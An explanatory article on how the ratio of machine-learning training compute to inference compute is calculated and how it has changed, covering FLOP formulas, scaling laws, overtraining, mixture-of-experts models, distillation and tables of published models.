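# Training Compute and Inference Compute in Machine Learning: How Their Ratio Has Moved and Whether the Pattern Will Last

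## What is the ratio of training compute to inference compute?

The ratio of training compute to inference compute compares the computation used to train a machine-learning model with the computation used to run it. In training, developers run a very large number of examples through a program full of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and keep correcting those numbers until the output is good. Inference is the further computation needed each time someone uses the trained model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) similarly distinguishes a development phase from a deployment phase. Training is the most compute-intensive part of development, but a developer does it only once for each model, and many copies of the finished model can then run side by side.

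Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures a chip's speed. By convention, training compute includes the final run that produces the model and excludes earlier experiments and failed runs.

Over the deep-learning era, developers have used more and more compute to train each leading model, while the price of using a model of any given ability has dropped. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that this price was falling by a factor of 13 a year. Forecasters want to know whether both trends will continue, partly because this affects how many copies of a new model its developer can run. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that doubling the world's compute would more than double what AI produces,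 since the extra compute would both make each copy more efficient and run more copies. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the implications for governance depend heavily on whether additional inference compute goes to outside customers or into training inside the laboratory.

### Counting the operations

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies the numbers that represent it by the parameters, layer after layer, to predict the next token. This is called a forward pass. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives this estimate and its main correction term. Inference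 consists only of forward passes, so answering a question takes about 2N FLOP for each token in the question and the answer.

Training adds a backward pass. Once the model has made its prediction, the training program compares it with the token that really came next, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error. A textbook chapter, How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, shows why this costs twice as much as going forward. In the forward direction each layer's block of parameters takes one matrix multiplication. In the backward direction it takes two of the same size: one gives the effect of the layer's parameters on the error, which the program needs in order to correct them, and the other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the program needs in order to continue to the layer below. That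 makes 4N on top of the original 2N. For a model trained on D tokens, then:

- training compute ≈ 6ND
- inference compute per token ≈ 2N

Dividing the first by the second gives the per-token ratio, 6ND / 2N = 3D.

The ratio, 3D, does not depend on the size of the model. For example, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B were each trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 3.7 × 10²³ and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP respectively. The larger model took more than twice as much compute to train, but it also takes more than twice as much per token to run, so both have a ratio of about 1.1 × 10¹⁴. This is also the number of tokens each model has to process in use before its inference has used as much compute as its training.

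OpenAI published the figures needed to estimate this ratio for its language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Training compute is about six times the product of those two numbers, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Processing one token in use takes about two FLOP per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 therefore took about as much compute as using it to process 900 billion tokens, or 900 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each.

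Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer holds a set of alternative blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in both formulas is the number of active parameters, those that process a given token. Trinity Large, another entry in the *UberWeb* table, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure about thirty times as large.

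An older shortcut comes from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which suggests that the compute for a single inference is close to the square root of the training compute, but warns of wide scatter. It works tolerably for GPT-3, where the square root is 5.6 × 10¹¹ and the actual figure is 3.5 × 10¹¹. For Trinity Large it gives 1.1 × 10¹², more than forty times the actual 2.6 × 10¹⁰. The shortcut is exact only when 2N equals the square root of 6ND, which requires D to be two thirds of N, or less than one training token per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, while Trinity Large had about 1,300 per active parameter. Where a developer discloses the token count, 3D is the safer estimate of the ratio.

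### What the formula leaves out

The first omission is attention, the operation through which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. Its compute per token grows with the length of the text, while 2N stays fixed. Brown and colleagues ignored it, reasoning that it typically took under 10% of the compute in the models they were counting, but it is harder to ignore over long texts. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention compute to all other compute as T/(8W), where T is the number of tokens in the context and W is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). With a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much compute as everything else at around 64,000 tokens. A model trained mostly on short passages but used on very long documents can therefore need twice 2N per token in use, and its true ratio is then nearer 1.5D than 3D.

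Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than ordinary training. The model generates attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the parameters shift towards whatever scored well. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method on chess-playing language models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They count 2N FLOP per token for generating the attempt, 6N for learning from it, and another 2N if the method also runs a frozen reference copy of the model over the same text, as theirs did. The total is 8N or 10N per token, compared with 6N for ordinary training, so R tokens of reinforcement learning add 4R or 5R to the ratio. A model with 10 trillion tokens of ordinary training and 1 trillion of reinforcement learning would have a ratio of 34 or 35 trillion, compared with 30 trillion without the reinforcement learning.

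That correction is modest unless R is large. The larger problem is conceptual, because part of the training compute is now inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that ordinary training passes over a fixed body of text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model changes with every update and has to keep generating new attempts, on the same software that serves customers. The sensible convention is to classify compute by its purpose, so that generating text counts as training when it is done to improve a model and as inference when it is done for a user.

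The third gap comes from counting in FLOP, because a FLOP does not always take the same amount of chip time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, split inference into two stages. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which resembles training and often keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for every token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that this second stage performs about two FLOP for each byte of parameters fetched, so little that the arithmetic units of a data-centre chip run at a single-digit percentage of their capacity.

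Suppose a chip reaches 40% of its peak speed in training and 4% in generating text. Each FLOP then takes ten times as long in generation as in training, so the ratio measured in chip-hours is 0.3D, a tenth of what the formula gives. Operators narrow the gap by batching, which produces tokens for many users from one reading of the parameters. Memory limits batching too, because each conversation needs its own store of intermediate results. How To Scale Your Model calculates that this store takes 8 gibibytes for a single conversation of about 8,000 tokens on a moderately large model, before applying any techniques to shrink it. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic but make the memory problem worse, because the system still has to hold all the parameters, including the inactive ones.

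Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's stock of chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in raw arithmetic had grown 2.6 times. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips. FLOP remain the best common unit for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to what inference costs.

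### Four quantities that people confuse

The per-token ratio, 3D with the corrections above, is nearly a fixed property of a model. It doesn't measure how much people use the model or what they use it for.

The per-task ratio divides training compute by the inference compute for one task, such as answering a question or repairing a program. If the model reads and writes a total of n tokens during the task, the ratio is roughly 3D/n. In the GPT-3 example, the ratio is 900 million for an exchange of 1,000 tokens. A model's ratio varies by task, and it falls sharply when the model writes out long working before it answers, as reasoning models do.

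The aggregate split is the share of a developer's compute, or the world's, that goes to developing models versus serving users. For a single model with N parameters trained on D tokens, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculate lifetime compute as 6N times the training tokens plus 2N times the inference tokens, so inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed 3D tokens in use. For a whole company, development compute also includes experiments, data generation and failed runs, along with the final training runs. The split can favour inference even when the per-token ratio is enormous, because, as Villalobos and Atkinson note, a single inference takes a tiny amount of compute compared with training, but all the inferences in a model's lifetime often take much more.

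Cost at fixed capability is the cost of running the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score, and it excludes training. Analysts repeat the measurement at a later date, usually with a different model, to see how the cost has changed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) does this for language models. Most statements that AI is getting cheaper refer to this measure, which can fall while individual bills rise. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* uses it to address a worry about models that need a great deal of inference. Developers cannot spread that expense over many users as they can with training, because each use incurs it again, but the cost of reaching any particular level of ability drops quickly.

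A hypothetical company illustrates how far the four can diverge. In its first year, it trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Customers use the model for 6 billion tasks, at 1,000 tokens each. In the second year, the company trains a successor with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The successor is much more capable, partly because it works through problems at length, using 50,000 tokens per task. Customers again use it for 6 billion tasks. Meanwhile, a rival releases a model with 5 billion active parameters that matches the first model's benchmark score, also using 1,000 tokens per task. For simplicity, the company does no other research.

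| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | up 5 times |
| Inference compute per token | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP | 1 × 10¹¹ FLOP | halved |
| Per-token ratio | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹³ | up 10 times |
| Inference compute per task | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | up 25 times |
| Per-task ratio | 6 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | down 5 times |
| Training's share of the company's compute | 50% | 17% | down by two thirds |
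| Cost of a task at the first model's score | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10¹³ FLOP | down 20 times |

The ratio of training compute to inference compute has risen if inference is measured per token and fallen if it is measured per task. How total compute is split between the two depends on demand as much as on engineering. If customers had brought only 600 million tasks in the second year, training's share would have risen to 67%, with every other row of the table unchanged. If a FLOP costs the same in both years, a customer satisfied with last year's quality now pays a twentieth of the old price per task, while one who insists on the company's best model pays 25 times as much.

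## How did the two kinds of compute grow up to 2022?

Up to 2022, training compute and the inference compute for a single use both grew for the best models. Training compute grew much faster, so the ratio of training compute to inference compute rose.

### Chess programs

Chess programs are an early example of the shift towards training, because the first champion programs had almost none. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves by search. It worked through possible sequences of moves and replies, then scored the position at the end of each. Engineers wrote the scoring rules and adjusted their weights between games. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 480 custom chips that searched 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for each move. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would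 need up to 40,000 instructions per position, which puts Deep Blue at about 8 trillion operations a second, or roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for a three-minute move.

Twenty years later DeepMind built AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training it on chess for nine hours and 44 million games. The training used 5,000 of Google's TPUs (chips designed for neural networks) to play the games and 64 of a newer generation to update the network. Most of the chips were therefore running inference to produce training data. The finished program then played 100 games at a minute a move against Stockfish, a champion program of the older kind, winning 28 and drawing 72. It searched 80,000 positions a second, against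 Stockfish's 70 million. DeepMind (2018) gave similar figures of 60,000 and roughly 60 million.

AlphaZero played on four TPUs and took one minute per move, so each move used four TPU-minutes. Its self-play training took 45,000 TPU-hours. If the training and match chips were equally fast, training used as much compute as 675,000 moves of match play, or around 10,000 long games. The same calculation for Deep Blue gives a number close to zero.

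The number of positions searched is a poor measure of compute here, because AlphaZero ran a deep neural network on each position while Stockfish applied a quick hand-made formula. The nearly thousandfold drop in positions therefore doesn't mean that compute per move fell by the same factor. At Deep Blue's 8 trillion operations a second, AlphaZero could have spent only 100 million operations on each of the 80,000 positions it searched a second. Neural networks of the time commonly needed more than that. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes 1.42 billion operations to process a single picture. AlphaZero very likely used more compute per second of play than Deep Blue did, in addition to the compute used to train it.

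### Training compute since 1952

The standard record of training compute for this period is *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems, the earliest from 1952. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Researchers were mostly getting more compute from better chips. After 2010, training compute doubled about every six months. The central estimate of 5.7 months means it grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, far more than better chips could supply, so developers must also have been using more chips or running them for longer.

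Sevilla and colleagues also identify a separate group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. At first these used 100 to 1,000 times as much training compute as other systems, and their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident in the distinction. They picked the group's members by intuition, then found a statistical threshold that fitted the choice. The estimate of slower growth is based on 16 models and could be noise. Among models that set a new record for training compute, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

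Earlier estimates show how much the doubling time depends on which systems are included. Amodei and Hernandez, working at OpenAI in 2018, found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Lyzhov found that it was more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much training compute as the largest model of 2017. Even in the larger dataset, the trend before 2010 comes from only 19 systems over nearly six decades, and a list of milestones omits most of the systems people trained. The acceleration around 2010 still looks robust, since starting the modern period in 2012 instead barely changes the doubling time. The growth rate of the largest training runs after 2015 is much less certain.

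### Compute for a single use

Nobody has assembled a comparable record for inference. Papers that introduce a model usually give its number of parameters but often omit the number of operations needed to run it. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) had to collect its figures from the original papers, later comparisons and public code, and used measuring tools on models for which those sources lacked the figures.

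The best series is for ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into categories. AlexNet got 56% of them right in 2012, using 1.42 billion FLOP per picture. The best model of 2021, a version of EfficientNet-L2, got 90.2% right, using 1,040 billion FLOP per picture. Compute per picture rose about 730-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every 11 months.

At the rate Sevilla and colleagues found, training compute would have grown about 500,000-fold over the same nine years, raising the ratio about 700-fold. This figure is rough because it compares two endpoints from one collection with an average trend from another, and small differences in doubling time compound. The uncertainty range for the doubling time from 2012 to 2022 is 4.9 to 6.7 months, which would put the growth in training compute between 70,000-fold and 4 million-fold. Even the lowest figure is almost a hundred times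 the growth in compute per picture.

The gap opened partly because some later image models trained on many more pictures than the standard ImageNet set contains. Extra pictures add to training compute, but they do not change the number of operations a trained model needs to classify a photograph.

The 730-fold rise describes only the most accurate models. EfficientNet-B1, published in 2019, used 1.40 billion FLOP per picture, almost exactly what AlexNet had used in 2012, and classified 79.1% of pictures correctly, far more than AlexNet. Desislavov and colleagues found that the most accurate models typically needed a lot of compute to run when they appeared, and that a model of similar accuracy needing far fewer operations followed within a couple of years. The compute needed for a given accuracy was therefore already falling while the most accurate models used more. Better chips slowed the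 rise in energy per use, which was still exponential for the leading models but nearly flat across all the image models together.

There is less evidence on language models. Desislavov and colleagues could include only models since 2017 for which they found an estimate of inference compute, mostly for inputs of 128 tokens. The pattern resembles the one for images, with inference compute growing steeply among the most demanding models and many other models needing less.

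Parameter counts offer a second, indirect measure of inference compute, since a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP per token. In the image collection, the correlation between parameters and FLOP was 0.994 for transformers but only 0.772 for convolutional networks, an older design that applies the same parameters at many places in a picture. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier found that parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months between 2000 and 2021, or grew 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. Training compute grew 4.3-fold a year after 2010, which again suggests that the ratio of training to inference compute rose steeply. Language models were an exception, because the doubling time of their parameter counts dropped between 2016 and 2018 to between four and eight months, about the same as that of training compute in general.

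### The square-root rule

The square-root rule of Villalobos and Atkinson comes from a plot of language models published since 2012. Under this rule, if training compute is C, inference compute is √C, and the ratio between them is also √C. A 10,000-fold increase in training compute would therefore raise both inference compute and the ratio 100-fold.

The ImageNet figures fit this surprisingly well, since the square root of 500,000 is about 700. The close fit is partly luck, because the prediction could have been anywhere from 270 to 2,100 given the uncertainty in the doubling time.

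The largest language models of 2020 to 2022 provide a closer test of the rule. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the parameters and training tokens of five of them and of its own model, Chinchilla. The table below uses those figures to calculate training compute (6ND) and inference compute per token (2N). Its last column divides the square root of training compute by inference compute per token, so a value of 1 means the rule is exactly right.

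| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per token (FLOP) | Per-token ratio | Square root ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 9.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 9.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 5.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 |
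| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 9.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 8.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.9 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹² | 5.5 |

For the first five models, the rule is off by at most a factor of 1.6. They had between half a token and two tokens of training data per parameter, close to the two thirds at which the rule is exact. Chinchilla had 20, and the rule overestimates its inference compute more than fivefold. The rule's accuracy therefore depended on how developers in those years happened to divide their compute budgets between model size and training data.

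The largest language models in the table are an exception to the general trend, because their ratio of training compute to inference compute per token barely changed for about two years. From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, training compute rose by a factor of 2.7 and inference compute per token tripled, so the ratio fell by a tenth. Developers of these models were putting nearly all their extra compute into model size, which does not affect the ratio.

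### What the scaling laws imply

Kaplan and colleagues gave developers a reason to favour larger models. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how the loss, the error in predicting the next token, fell as they added parameters, data and compute. Larger models reached a given loss on fewer tokens. The best way to use a bigger compute budget was therefore to train a much bigger model on only slightly more text, and to stop well before it had finished improving. In their fit, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens, D, as C^0.27. The per-token ratio, 3D, therefore also grows as C^0.27.

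Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different result from more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best size in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which showed a clear minimum in the loss. Finally they fitted a formula to the results:

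L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part that no model could remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training data. Since training compute is 6ND, a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1% larger must train it on about 1% less data. At the best size, the gain from the first change exactly cancels the loss from the second, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining this with C = 6ND gives:

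- best model size, and so inference compute per token, grows as C^(β/(α+β))
- best number of training tokens, and so the per-token ratio, grows as C^(α/(α+β))

The best split of compute between model size and training data depends on which penalty shrinks faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which repeats this derivation, notes that the measured α and β are nearly equal. The best model size and number of training tokens therefore each grow as compute raised to a power of about one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter stays roughly constant, at around 20. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

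A 10,000-fold increase in training compute works out as follows under the two laws:

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and inference compute per token | up about 830 times | up 100 times |
| Training tokens and per-token ratio | up about 12 times | up 100 times |

If a developer follows either law and uses more training compute, the resulting model needs substantially more inference compute per token, though the laws differ on how much more. With the lowest of Hoffmann and colleagues' three exponents, the ratio would rise about 145-fold instead of 100-fold.

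Later work mostly supports the second law. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the disagreement on the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, which developers normally lower as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so early measurements came before the rate had dropped and made short training look worse than it was. They had also used mostly very small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out those that convert tokens into numbers, which are a large share of a small model, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted the total. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes an experiment in which the exponent for model size dropped from about 0.88 to about 0.50 after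 correcting for counting, the gradual warm-up of the learning rate and the tuning of the training algorithm.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the exponent. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, mentions later research in which size and data again grew roughly in proportion, but better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. *Skaling* (2026) fits a formula that lets the two penalties interact, and its best number of tokens per parameter increasingly differs from Hoffmann and colleagues' as training budgets grow, reaching a 100-fold difference at the largest. For a given training budget, the number of tokens varies with the square root of tokens per parameter, so the per-token ratio would differ tenfold. This difference matters little for the models of 2022, but it is a reason not to extend either law far beyond them.

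Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also needed a quarter of the compute per token, so the per-token ratio rose 4.7-fold with no increase in the training budget. The law did not include the compute needed to run a model after training, and developers who did consider it soon trained small models for even longer.

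## Why have developers trained smaller models for longer since 2022?

Compute-optimal training does not account for the compute needed to run a model, and a popular model can process far more text in use than in training. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by overtraining, which means making the model smaller and training it on more text than is compute-optimal. Compared with a compute-optimal model of the same quality, an overtrained model takes more compute to train and less to run, so its ratio of training compute to inference compute is higher.

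### The arithmetic of overtraining

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues turned the problem round. They fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute over the model's life:

minimise 6ND + 2NI, while keeping E + A/N^α + B/D^β = L

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as before. I is the number of tokens the model will process once deployed, and L is the target loss. The method assumes that the developer can forecast I before training, and that demand depends on the model's quality, not its size.

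If nobody uses the model, the best size is the compute-optimal one, where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With users, the condition becomes:

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + I/3D)

The last bracket is lifetime compute divided by training compute. When I is small compared with D, this ratio is close to 1 and the compute-optimal size is still about right. As I grows, the best model has fewer parameters and is trained on more data. The equations have no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

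In one of their cases, a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use. The table shows the calculation for this case, using the constants they took from Hoffmann and colleagues (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.336, β = 0.283).

| | Compute-optimal model | Overtrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13.6 billion |
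| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
| Penalty for too few parameters | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Penalty for too little data | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Loss | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Training compute | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Inference compute for 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total compute | 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Per-token ratio | 4.7 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹³ |

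Training takes 29% more compute, but total compute falls by 28%. The savings at inference offset the extra training compute once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. When demand is low, the savings are very small. For a developer who wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects only 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more data.

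These figures depend on uncertain constants. The constants give the compute-optimal model in the table 52 tokens per parameter, well above the usual 20. A later replication also found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their published constants in a way that biases predictions.

Developers have a stronger incentive to train smaller models for longer when they minimise cost rather than FLOP, because chips work much less efficiently when they generate text. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and in reading prompts, but only 1% in writing answers. Suppose a developer wants to match a compute-optimal model of 70 billion parameters and serve 10 trillion tokens. Minimising FLOP leads to 41.6 billion parameters, 7.9 trillion training tokens and a saving of 12%, while minimising cost leads to 21.5 billion parameters, 27 trillion training tokens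 and a saving of 54%. The 1% figure is pessimistic because operators who batch many users together do better, so the real incentive probably lies between these two results.

### Does very long training work?

The formula predicts that more data always helps, but Hoffmann and colleagues had rarely trained models on more than 100 tokens per parameter. De Vries had suggested in 2023 that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model, however much text it was trained on. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. With longer training, loss kept falling and average scores on a broad set of language tests kept rising throughout the range tested.

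The evidence for the most extreme training lengths comes from very small models. Sardana and colleagues trained only their 150-million-parameter model on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on at most 500, and the largest model only once, on 20. When they fitted the formula's constants only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, the resulting curve also overstated the benefit of training for longer. For very heavy use, the best model is therefore probably somewhat larger than the formula predicts.

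Developers have trained small models on increasingly large amounts of data. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its first Llama model on 1 trillion tokens, citing the lower inference cost of small models. It used 2 trillion for the same size of Llama 2, and 15 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024. The ratio of training tokens to parameters thus rose from 143 to almost 1,900.

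### Mixture-of-experts models

Overtraining saves inference compute by shrinking the whole model. A mixture-of-experts design reduces only the part that processes each token.

Mixtral 8x7B, an early open mixture-of-experts model, has eight blocks, called experts, in each layer and uses two of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and rates its quality as equal to that of Llama 2 70B, a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Running Mixtral therefore requires memory for 47 billion parameters but only the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) says mixture-of-experts models are harder to serve than dense ones, because memory access is irregular and an expert that receives too many tokens can become a bottleneck.

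A mixture-of-experts design does not by itself change the ratio of training compute to inference compute per token, because it cuts both equally. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, contains a nearly controlled comparison. Its developers trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 4.7 billion active parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. It took 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, compared with 4.3 × 10²⁴ for the dense model, and its inference compute per token was lower by the same factor of seven. Both models therefore have a ratio of 6.6 × 10¹³. The mixture-of-experts model's benchmark results may partly reflect other changes, since the developers also modified its attention layers.

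The ratio rises when a developer uses the saved compute to train on more text. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov uses published experiments to estimate how much more text sparse models need. He estimates that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times that of a dense model if the model uses an eighth of its parameters on each token, and about six times if it uses a thirtieth. For a fixed amount of training compute, the sixfold increase would raise the per-token ratio by a factor of the square root of six, or about 2.4.

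### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The simplest way is to add text generated by the teacher to the student's training data. If the developer has access to the teacher's internal workings, the student can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token the teacher outputs.

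Distillation can also merge several models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks. It then had a single student model write its own answers, and trained the student to bring its probabilities closer to those of the specialists. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes and Oratis on another Chinese model, reports that its developer combined nine specialists in a similar way. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits distillation with most of the improvement in inference efficiency, but companies publish too little about their small models for anyone to measure its share.

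Distillation makes it hard to say how much compute went into training a model. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. It then writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion active parameters, which trains on 20 trillion tokens in all. The student's per-token ratio could be any of these:

- 6 × 10¹³, counting only the student's own training run
- 1.1 × 10¹⁴, adding the compute the teacher used to write the text
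- 7.1 × 10¹⁴, also adding the compute used to train the teacher

The compute used to generate the teacher's text belongs in the student's training compute, because the text was generated to improve the student. The teacher's own training should usually be counted once, in the developer's R&D compute. One teacher can produce many students and also serve customers, so adding its training to every student would count the same operations repeatedly. Specialist models like DeepSeek's are a reasonable exception if the developer built them only to be merged, since training them was a stage in making the final model.

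### Ratios for published models

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish both the active parameter count and the number of training tokens. The table below covers only pre-training, the main run over a large body of text, because comparable figures do not exist for reinforcement learning or the compute used by any teacher model. Besides the models already discussed, it includes Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and a small Qwen3 model described in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

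| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Per-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9.0 × 10¹¹ |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10¹² |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
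| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10¹³ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 10,900 | 7.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹³ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10¹³ |
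| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10¹³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹³ |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 2026 | 3.7 billion | 3.7 billion | 22 trillion | 5,900 | 4.9 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10¹³ |
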